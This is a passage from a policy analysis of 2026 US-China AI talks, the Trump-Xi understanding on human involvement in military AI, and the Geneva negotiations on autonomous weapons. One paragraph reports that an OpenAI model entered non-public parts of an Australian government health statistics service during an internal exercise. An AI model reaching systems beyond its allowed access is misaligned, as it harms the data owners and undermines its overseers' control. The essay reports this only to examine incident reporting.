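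Bessent then met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on the weekend of 19 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) placed the AI talks within consultations on trade. Both men oversee economic policy. This arrangement makes sense if the main worry is losing control of a commercial model, but it is an odd way to reduce the risk of war, since neither man commands any forces. At the meeting, the Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

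### Two accounts of the September summit

Trump and Xi approved the idea in Washington a few days later, and their governments published separate statements. Lonergan and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) compare those statements.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
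| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same, and to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" |
| Human control | Bessent put human authority over important decisions on the agenda for November | "AI must be kept under human control" |
| Warnings | "A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A mechanism for communicating about AI-related incidents |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |

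The American and Chinese accounts agree on most of the substance but differ on what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But Beijing's statement called it AI, and so did the Chinese account of the next summit in November. Perhaps Xi was being polite, or perhaps the translators kept the ordinary Chinese term. Either way, an American report of what the two leaders agreed is not always a good guide to what China will officially endorse.

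The American official Kratsios wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### What is the incident channel for?

The channel seems to be meant for accidents with advanced AI models, not military accidents in general. Bessent has described it as a way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. China's foreign ministry listed military communications separately, saying the two countries had agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The one-page Chinese statement gave few details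 and did not connect the memorandum with AI. If an uncrewed patrol boat rammed a frigate, the navies would presumably use whatever the memorandum sets up, and Bessent's channel might not be used.

The division does not clearly cover advanced models that run inside military systems. If a language model in an American headquarters sent faulty instructions to a group of drones, the incident could fall under both arrangements or neither. Officials would have to settle that in advance, since they would have little time afterwards.

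Nobody has said publicly who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what a government should do when it receives an alert. Much would depend on these details in a case like the one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that patient records had been accessed.

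Suppose the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead. The ministry would see an intrusion from an American address and could not easily tell a runaway test from an intelligence operation. For the channel to help, OpenAI would first have to notice what its model had done and tell the US government. An American official would then have to decide that the incident was serious enough to report, and know whom to call in Beijing. Finally, the Chinese official who took the call would have to believe the explanation. The September agreement deals only with the call. EconoTimes cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who fears that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

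The US government would also need to receive the company's report quickly. That depends on American law and company policy, so the United States could speed up reporting without China's help.

### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes three versions of it:

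- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first version covers every military decision in which AI has a part. The other two cover only major actions, and the last of these only the moment of launch. Bessent gave the first two in a single sentence, as if they meant the same thing, but they would have different effects on real weapons:

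| Situation | If the rule covers "any military decisions" | If it covers only "major military actions" |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's defences shoot down a missile while a sailor supervises | Allowed if supervising counts as being involved | Allowed |
| A drone picks its own target in an area that a commander chose | Allowed if choosing the area counts as being involved | Allowed, unless the strike is a major one |
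| An officer takes five seconds to approve a target that software proposed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A computer orders a missile barrage with nobody's approval | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The broad version could conflict with Pentagon policy, because Directive 3000.09 permits some weapons that have passed a review to choose their own targets. The narrow version would require almost nothing new of the United States. Both versions allow the officer's five-second approval, since a person can be "involved" without understanding the decision or having time to change it. In 2024 Biden and Xi used the stronger word "control", but only for nuclear weapons.

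China has not confirmed any of the three versions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the account on the Chinese government's website, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's remark, not as an agreement between the two leaders, and does not mention military decisions. Its summary of Trump's remarks does not mention AI.

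Trump's remarks do not make clear what the two countries agreed. He said that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). But he also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two remarks are compatible if by "guardrails" he meant voluntary practices.

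Neither government appears to have published a text of the understanding. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

There are some reasons to believe Bessent. He was in Shenzhen, and in a speech on 10 November he had said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The subject was therefore on the American agenda before the leaders met. Beijing has also accepted something similar for nuclear weapons, so it has no obvious reason to reject the idea.

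China's silence is still strange, because it has been willing to publicise agreements on AI. After the May summit, China announced the AI dialogue and the White House left it out. One explanation that fits all the accounts is that Xi repeated his general formula about human control, Trump agreed with it, and Bessent applied it to military decisions when he described it on television. The leaders may instead have discussed weapons explicitly, and China chose not to say so. Until one of the governments publishes more, readers can safely conclude only that an American cabinet member has described an oral understanding, and that his descriptions of its scope have varied.

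On the same day, Trump, Xi and Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. It repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, without setting a date. Reuters does not mention AI in describing the declaration, which would have been a natural place to bring Russia into the 2024 promise on human control. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

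It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but as of 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange. By early December, there seem to have been no reports that officials had held it. They may regard the leaders' hour together as the exchange. If so, it can hardly have covered model testing in much detail, because Trump and Xi also discussed Taiwan, trade and Iran.

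### What does China want from the talks?

China gives the fullest official statement of its aims in a 2021 position paper. It warns that military AI could lead to miscalculation and "escalation of conflicts", and damage "global strategic balance and stability". Horowitz and Kahn worried about much the same dangers. But China also urges the major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI, a phrase that comes close to describing Hegseth's goal of "Military AI Dominance".

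A country that is behind has an obvious interest in asking the leader not to pull further ahead. Beijing's warning about escalation may still be sincere, since a weaker country may have more to fear from an accident. But this interest means that Beijing's idea of safety includes a limit on how far one country can get ahead of another, which the 2021 argument was meant to keep out of the bargain. The two governments therefore disagree more than their shared phrases about human control suggest.

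Beijing also wants to be treated as an equal. Guo described the countries as "two major AI powers", and in Shenzhen Xi spoke of respect, fairness and reciprocity. Xi wants what he calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and he applies "strategic stability" to relations as a whole, including trade, not only to the nuclear balance. In Xinhua's summary, AI comes after drugs, illegal migration and online fraud, and just before a warning about Taiwan. This order suggests that Beijing sees AI talks as one benefit of good relations, and that it could withdraw them if relations worsened, as it has done with military talks before.

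Another difference, according to Lonergan, is that the Chinese government judges AI's security risks partly by how they affect the Communist Party's hold on power. The phrase "misuse and abuse of AI" in its September statement might then cover a foreign chatbot that spreads criticism of the party. If Beijing reported such a chatbot as an incident, Washington would probably not accept that anything had gone wrong.

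Analysts disagree most about chips. McGuire thinks Beijing comes to these talks to get technology because it is afraid of falling further behind, and there is some evidence for this view. Chinese diplomats used the Geneva meeting to protest against American restrictions, and after the May summit an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that pressure in Washington for tighter chip controls had not eased.

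Chinese state media and other Chinese commentators, by contrast, said before the September summit that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times reported. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South. The commentators expected more American curbs whatever happened in the talks. State media are a poor guide to what officials think in private, but which view officials hold affects what Washington can bargain with. If Beijing believes it is losing, it will ask for chips in return for cooperation. If it believes that curbs are coming anyway and will only spur on its own firms, Washington cannot get much by offering to relax them.

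### Did China break the 2015 cyber agreement?

Sceptics often point to an earlier promise between the two countries' leaders. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to help its own companies. The agreement did not ban ordinary spying on governments and armed forces. Like the recent agreements on AI, it was a political commitment without inspectors.

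The agreement seemed to work at first, but the fall in hacking had begun more than a year earlier. In June 2016 the American security firm FireEye reported that break-ins by hacking groups it linked to China had dropped steeply, starting in mid-2014. FireEye suspected that Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, the public exposure of Chinese hackers and pressure from the US government had all contributed. Some hackers may also have become better at hiding.

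The improvement did not last. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with hacking companies in many countries, and said the men had acted in association with China's Ministry of State Security. The Justice Department said the hacking violated China's commitment. Beijing denied the accusation.

The evidence is slightly more favorable to China than Stokes and Remler's brief mention of the deal suggests. China may have complied for a year or two, then stopped when relations soured or the temptation grew. If so, it perhaps complied because it was already changing how its hackers worked and American sanctions looked likely, so the agreement itself would deserve little credit.

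The cyber agreement is a better guide to some AI promises than to others. A government gains from stealing trade secrets, so it is always tempted to break a promise to stop. It gains nothing similar from ignoring an incident channel, although it may fail to use one out of embarrassment or anger. A promise to keep people involved in military decisions is more like the cyber agreement, because breaking it could make a force faster in battle. That promise would also be harder to police. Companies and security firms can find traces of a break-in on their own networks, but no foreign investigator can look inside a Chinese command post to see whether an officer still approves each strike.

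### What Washington can learn by talking

Some former American officials support the talks more for the information they provide about China than out of trust. Jeannette Chu handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. According to Chow, she told an audience in San Francisco in July 2026 that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures. Without it, she argued, the United States could no longer understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

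Her argument does not depend on China keeping any promise, because American officials could still learn which failures worry their counterparts, which terms they use and who has authority to decide. Chinese officials can learn the same about the United States, but China is the more closed country and so probably reveals more new information, as it would with inspections.

Chu's last remark also shows the difficulty. If American delegates come looking for weaknesses their country can exploit, the Chinese will bring prepared statements and leave their engineers at home. At the 1973 naval review, American delegates followed a rule against prying. The AI dialogue has no such rule, and one of its purposes, in Bessent's words, is "moving from opaque to more transparency".

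Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. For instance, each side could describe how it checks whether a model will help to build a biological weapon. Each would learn little about the other's armed forces but would find out whether the other sends people who know the subject.

So far there is little sign that the United States has learned anything from the talks. The governments have met only a few times, and they would probably keep any useful discovery secret. Chu and the other former officials drew on their own experience in government to describe what dialogue can do, and had no results from the new round to report.

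### Talks and chip controls in the same week

The Commerce Department announced its rule on overseas data centres on Monday 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The meeting still went ahead, which is a small sign that the two countries can compete and cooperate at once. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The two expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

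Bessent said American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. But he also said "there's nothing to do with competition" in agreeing that a person should be involved in launching a major military operation.

Bessent is right that the rule has nothing to do with competition if it covers only major operations, as it does in one of his versions. No American president plans to let a computer start a war, so the United States would lose nothing by promising not to. But if the rule covers every military decision, as in his other version, it matters a good deal to competition, because a force that needs a person's approval for each interception or drone strike may lose to one that doesn't. Bessent's confidence that the United States gives up nothing suggests that he had the narrower version in mind.

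The narrow version is a weak test, however. China may have let the chip rule pass because the understanding placed no obligations on China either. It had other reasons to keep the summit friendly, including a trade truce that was due to expire on 10 January. It may also mind chip controls less than it used to. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200 chips they were allowed to have. The episode shows that the leaders of rival countries can endorse a principle, but not that either would keep to a rule that delayed a weapon.

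Bessent, who leads the safety talks, said in June that the biggest risk to America from AI was that China might get ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He thus ranks falling behind China above accidents. Horowitz and Kahn would not necessarily object, because they meant their argument for governments that want to win. But it also required measures that make accidents less likely, and a drone engineer or a ship's captain gets no instructions from an unpublished understanding.

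The memorandum on military crises could do more, since it might specify whom officers should call and how quickly they should answer. Signing it would be a better test than another statement by the two leaders. An even better test would be whether Chinese officials answered a call during a dispute with the United States.

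## How has the United States treated rules made with many countries?

China is only one of the countries whose military AI could cause an accident, and rules that many governments adopt could cover the others. The United States has generally favored such rules when they were voluntary and drew on its own practice, and has resisted them when they might bind its forces. Since Trump returned to office, it has lost interest even in some of the voluntary ones.

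### The Political Declaration

The State Department issued the Political Declaration in February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague. Other governments began endorsing a revised version that November. A state that endorses it undertakes to:

- have senior officials oversee AI in weapons and in other uses where a failure would be serious;
- review new systems for compliance with the laws of war;
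- train the people who use or approve a system to understand its limits and guard against automation bias;
- give each system a defined purpose, and test it for that purpose throughout its service life;
- build in ways to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

This resembles Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's ethical principles, so the United States was largely asking other armed forces to do what it had already told its own to do. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other governments endorsed left this out. Biden and Xi took up the point separately a year later.

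Some counts of the declaration's endorsers are a few lower than Horowitz's sixty, probably because governments joined at different times. Neither China nor Russia has endorsed it, so it does more to prevent accidents among America's friends than between rivals. No one checks whether states comply. In 2024 the endorsing states set up working groups on testing, accountability and oversight, through which a small navy could learn how a larger one decides that a system is ready for service.

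The declaration's standing under Trump is unclear. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn refer to the capacity-building work "previously done" under it and suggest that another forum take over some of that work. This implies that the work has stopped, or at least that other countries can't rely on it. The United States does not seem to have withdrawn its endorsement, but it now lists testing among its "blockers", which leaves it poorly placed to lead a working group on testing.

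### REAIM without the great powers

Countries other than the United States have led REAIM. The Dutch government launched it in 2023, South Korea and Singapore organised the 2024 summit, and the most recent summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Each summit produced a document for governments to endorse. None of the documents is enforceable, and few governments would dispute most of the commitments, such as using AI in line with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war.

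| Year | Document | Governments endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 | No | No |

Horowitz and Kahn blame the fall in signatories on uncertainty about the United States. Trump has unsettled America's relations with other countries, especially NATO allies, and governments unsure of their standing with the United States hesitate to sign principles that a great power might oppose. The United States and China also sent much smaller delegations to Spain than to South Korea.

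The record fits this explanation fairly well. China had already declined to endorse the 2024 document, and about sixty governments endorsed it anyway, so China's absence alone cannot explain the drop. The American absence was new in 2026, but other things had also changed, and Horowitz and Kahn cite no government that stayed away for the reason they give.

Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers, meaning countries with capable armed forces but less power than the United States or China, to keep REAIM going. These countries created the process and could use it to train officials, compare policies and work out confidence-building measures. They would keep inviting Washington and Beijing but stop worrying about whether either attended. Horowitz and Kahn think it would be a mistake to wait for Washington's approach to settle, because armed forces are adopting AI now with haphazard policies or none.

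The proposal would help most with accidents any armed force could have. A country buying its first autonomous patrol boats could learn from Spain or South Korea how to test them. The proposal would do much less to prevent a collision between an American boat and a Chinese frigate, since no set of middle powers can tell either navy how to behave. Five years after first making their argument, Horowitz and Kahn still think cooperation is possible without limiting states' use of AI, but they no longer count on the United States to organise it.

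### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no country can block its resolutions, but they do not bind anyone. In 2023, 164 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons put forward by Austria and 43 co-sponsors (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2024). The United States voted for it, Russia voted against it and China abstained. The Netherlands and South Korea won approval for a broader resolution on military AI in December 2024, over Russia's opposition.

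Support for action on autonomous weapons was about as wide in October 2026, when 163 states backed a new resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The other 30 of the UN's 193 members could include every major military power.

The 2023 resolution invited governments to send the UN their views. In its reply, the United States praised the CCW's expert group, whose delegations often include soldiers, engineers and lawyers. It also said the group's mandate pointed towards "the ultimate goal of producing an instrument", which can mean a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. The group works by consensus, so the United States was steering the subject towards a forum where it had a veto.

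### How the American position hardened

The United States was already resisting a treaty before Trump's second term. In December 2021, under Biden, an American official in Geneva rejected a "legally-binding instrument" and proposed a voluntary code of conduct, according to AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021).

Still, the Biden administration remained open to a later treaty on autonomous weapons. A State Department spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that negotiating one while governments disagreed so deeply was "likely to fail". The spokesperson said countries should first clarify how existing law restricts these weapons, and could then "responsibly develop" a formal treaty. The spokesperson offered a joint proposal with five allies as the starting point.

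That proposal became a set of draft articles listing prohibitions and other measures based on humanitarian law. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States as sponsors. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had joined them by the following year, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. So American diplomats were still gaining allies' support for their own text two years before the decisive conference.

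In March 2026 the American delegation objected to the phrase "human control" in the expert group's draft and proposed "good faith human judgment and care" instead. An officer can exercise judgment by choosing where and when to send a weapon, but control might require the ability to stop it after launch. Directive 3000.09 uses the word "judgment", so the American wording would have left Pentagon policy unchanged.

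The group had to finish its text in September. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that a majority supported the draft, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States also made formal diplomatic approaches to at least six countries to win support for its view of the draft. One diplomat took these approaches as a sign that the Americans wanted a consensus. That reading is reasonable, because a government that only wanted to block the text would not have needed other countries' support.

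Nearly 130 countries then agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold, who works for an advocacy group that favours a treaty, calls it "heavily watered-down". The text still gave the November conference a starting point for negotiations.

### Who wanted what in Geneva

The CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 for their seventh review conference. Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. In August he and the head of the Red Cross said the conference "offers the clearest path available" to binding rules (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). In a video message to the delegates, Guterres asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

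The main positions, as reported before and during the week, were far apart:

| Government | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiate a binding protocol within one year |
| The Swiss chair | Negotiate a binding protocol within two years |
| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiate, but leave open whether the result is binding |
| United States | Spend five more years on a non-binding text |
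| Russia | No negotiations |
| China | Supportive of a new protocol, or willing to accept one |

Counts of the treaty's supporters differ because they measure different kinds of support. Stop Killer Robots (2026) lists 130 countries that have ever backed a binding instrument and over 70 that were ready to negotiate from the expert group's text. The 130 must include some countries outside the CCW. Midway through the conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Even the lowest of these numbers is more than half of the CCW's membership, but under the consensus rule a single objection can block the treaty.

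Accounts of the allies' positions also vary. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to two EU diplomats, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel joined the United States in resisting binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument". Those two positions could be described as either resistance or compromise, depending on whether an activist or a diplomat is describing them.

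There is little evidence on China. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian, lists China and Iran among the states that expressed support for a protocol or willingness to accept one. China risked little by doing so, because it knew that Russia would probably block negotiations and because the ban it has wanted is narrow. In a 2022 paper for the expert group, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so banning it would affect almost none of China's own programmes.

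### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Because decisions need consensus, the objection stopped formal talks and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations carried on informally. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians were filibustering and not acting in good faith, but that the Americans were looking for wording everyone could accept.

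The text shrank as the week went on. Løvold describes the stages:

| Time | What the draft would have had governments do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
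| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions |

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind. Russia also argued, much as the United States did, that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons. A Brazilian diplomat said that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria conceded in the last hours because they feared going home with nothing.

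Negotiators announced the result early on 21 November. The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the deal a "significant achievement" but said people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners were harsher, and one called the deal a "nothing burger" in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

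The United States did better than the treaty's supporters but did not get everything it wanted. It got two years instead of five, and it accepted a text whose status is open rather than a non-binding one. Because the new mandate also requires consensus, the United States can still block a binding protocol in 2028, and so can Russia. Russia's objections were the main reason the word "negotiate" was removed. If Russia had dropped them, the United States would have had to say openly whether it would block negotiations alone, and nobody knows what it would have done.

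### The American case against binding rules

The United States made four main arguments in a working paper on 4 November, which Edwards quotes. It said that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, and that governments can adopt and update voluntary rules faster as technology changes. It also said that a treaty would create separate legal regimes, because it would bind only the countries that ratified it, and that nobody has shown that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate or cause excessive injury.

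The point about speed is hard to reconcile with Washington's request for five years to write voluntary guidelines, when its opponents wanted one or two to write a treaty. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on earlier weapons treaties, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate one in 15 months. But voluntary rules would be easier to revise, since changing a treaty means persuading its members to ratify the change. That could be an advantage for rules about software.

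The concern about separate regimes is stronger. Suppose an American and a Belgian ship are defending the same convoy, and only Belgium has ratified a treaty that restricts autonomous weapons. The two captains may have to follow different rules against the same drones. A voluntary text avoids this legal split, but only because both captains are free to ignore it.

The longest-standing American argument is that autonomy can protect civilians. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, a working paper for the expert group, argued that new technology could help reduce civilian casualties, and the 2026 paper claims that appropriate autonomous functions already lower the risk to civilians. A missile that recognises an ambulance and breaks off its attack is better than one that flies on. This is a reason to allow some autonomous functions, but not to reject every prohibition.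 A treaty could permit such a missile and still ban weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict.

The history of arms control also gives Washington's position some support, since binding agreements have not done much better than informal ones. Software is hard to inspect, and a rival that cheated on a treaty would gain more than one that ignored guidelines, because the countries that kept the treaty would have given up more.

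### The case for a treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross says in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know who or what it will hit. But humanitarian law requires a commander to direct attacks at military targets and call off any that would do excessive harm to civilians.

In a hypothetical case, a commander sends a drone to search an area for six hours and destroy any missile launcher it finds. There are no civilians in the area at launch. Five hours later, a launcher parks beside a school bus, and the drone recognises the launcher and strikes it. The drone has worked as designed, so this is not an accident in the usual sense. Yet nobody weighed the children's lives against the value of the target, because the commander was no longer making the decision and the drone could not make that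 judgment.

Both sides agree that the commander remains responsible. American officials would say that existing law already required the commander to choose a smaller area or a shorter time. The Red Cross thinks the law should spell out such limits because its present rules do not address these risks specifically enough, as The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. Without agreed limits, one armed force might allow the drone ten minutes and another a week, and each could claim to be obeying the law.

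The disagreement is therefore partly about detail, and diplomats could narrow it. The Red Cross's moral objection leaves less room for compromise. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that letting an algorithm decide who lives or dies is "not something that you can fix with better technology". On this view, even a drone that never made a mistake should not choose to kill a person. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, accordingly wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on systems nobody can adequately predict or control.

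Someone who judges weapons by their results will object that if a machine killed fewer civilians than a tired soldier would, banning it would cost lives. The Red Cross can answer that no government has shown this for attacks on people in a crowded city, and that having a human decide has value in itself. More testing could settle whether machines kill fewer civilians, but not the moral question of whether a human should decide.

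Supporters also worry about who will get these weapons. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with dangerous technologies, points out that criminals and armed groups can buy or even build them, unlike nuclear weapons. A treaty among governments would not bind such groups, but it could make the weapons scarcer by restricting what manufacturers sell. This argument should particularly interest the United States, whose military lead depends on expensive ships and aircraft that weaker opponents could destroy with cheap machines.

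A treaty would do little about most of the harm that drones now cause. The UN attributes 80 percent of this year's civilian deaths in Sudan to drones, but remote operators still steer most of the drones used in such wars. Activists say that armed drones have already chosen their own targets in a few places, but that such drones are not yet widespread. Limits are easiest to accept before armed forces come to depend on a weapon, so if the activists are right, governments still have time to set them.

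### Working with allies on testing and data

Some cooperation strengthens the United States without requiring it to give anything up. In *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called allies an "asymmetric asset" because the United States fights in coalitions while China and Russia often act alone. It argued that the Pentagon could use existing defence science agreements, staff exchanges and NATO bodies for military AI without waiting for new treaties.

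Allies can help in several ways:

- **Testing.** A model that identifies ships may work off California and fail in Arctic fog. Norway could test it in conditions the US Navy seldom sees, and both navies would learn where it breaks down.
- **Data.** Allies' aircraft and ships record equipment and tactics that American sensors have missed, and a model trained on both sets of data should make fewer mistakes.
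- **Interoperability.** If allies agree on data formats, a Japanese radar can pass a target to an American ship without an officer retyping it.
- **People.** Officers who have served in each other's units know which systems their partners trust, and why.

The categories are CSET's, with examples added for illustration. CSET found that joint testing was important and underused, and that the main agreements left out many partners in the Indo-Pacific, where a war with China would take place. These measures mostly help the United States field AI, but they could also prevent accidents between allies, such as the Patriot shootings of 2003.

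Shared data can leak through an ally with weak security, and shared test results reveal a system's faults to everyone who sees them. Progress on sharing also seems slow. According to Defense News, a NATO official said in May 2026 that the alliance's 32 members share commercial data through "exceptions and workarounds". These workarounds depend on people who want to help, so the political strain between Washington and Europe is also a military problem.

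CSET viewed cooperation with allies more broadly than Hegseth's memorandum does, and included agreement on policy. An ally that considers a weapon unlawful may refuse to supply data for it, even if the two countries' computers connect well.

### Does stepping back cost the United States influence?

The United States has treated rules made with many countries differently depending on how each forum makes decisions. It stayed in the CCW, kept its veto, lobbied, and obtained a mandate it could accept. At REAIM, where no country has a veto, a government that stays away loses its part in writing the document.

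The fall from about sixty endorsements to 35 is the best evidence that American participation matters. If governments hesitated because the United States was absent, it still had influence over them, and it used that influence, perhaps unintentionally, to weaken voluntary commitments that placed almost no burden on it and that its own policy already contained. Large numbers of governments endorsing documents without waiting for the Americans would suggest a lasting loss of influence, but that had not happened by February 2026.

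The CCW offers a hint of such a shift. In 2024 nine allies sponsored a text that the United States had helped write. In 2026 Belgium, a NATO member, helped lead the campaign for a treaty, and the Guardian reported that European and NATO states, including Ukraine, were willing to accept a new protocol. But Britain, Japan and South Korea, three of the original sponsors, still resisted binding rules in November. There is no sign yet that the United States' closest partners on this subject have abandoned it.

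It is also difficult to separate American influence from Russian obstruction in Geneva. Russia's willingness to take most of the blame was convenient for Washington, but the United States won by siding with a rival against many friendly countries. That same week, Bessent was describing an understanding with Xi to keep humans involved in military decisions. American diplomats mentioned the conversations with Xi to the conference but still declined to commit to a treaty.

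Løvold argues that states serious about a treaty on autonomous weapons will have to pursue it outside the CCW, where a majority could write one without American or Russian consent. Governments did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States joined neither treaty, but many of its allies did, and they have since had to work out how far their forces may help American forces that use the banned weapons. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would make this harder, because coalitions use software and data in everything they do. A Belgian officer in an American-led headquarters might have to ask whether it was lawful to pass on a radar track that an autonomous drone might use.

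American diplomats have until 2028 to prevent that. They could offer binding limits on weapons they say they don't want, such as ones that nobody can predict or switch off, in exchange for clear permission for ship defences and joint operations. China's stated position suggests that it could accept such a deal. Russia could still block it in the CCW, but without American support.
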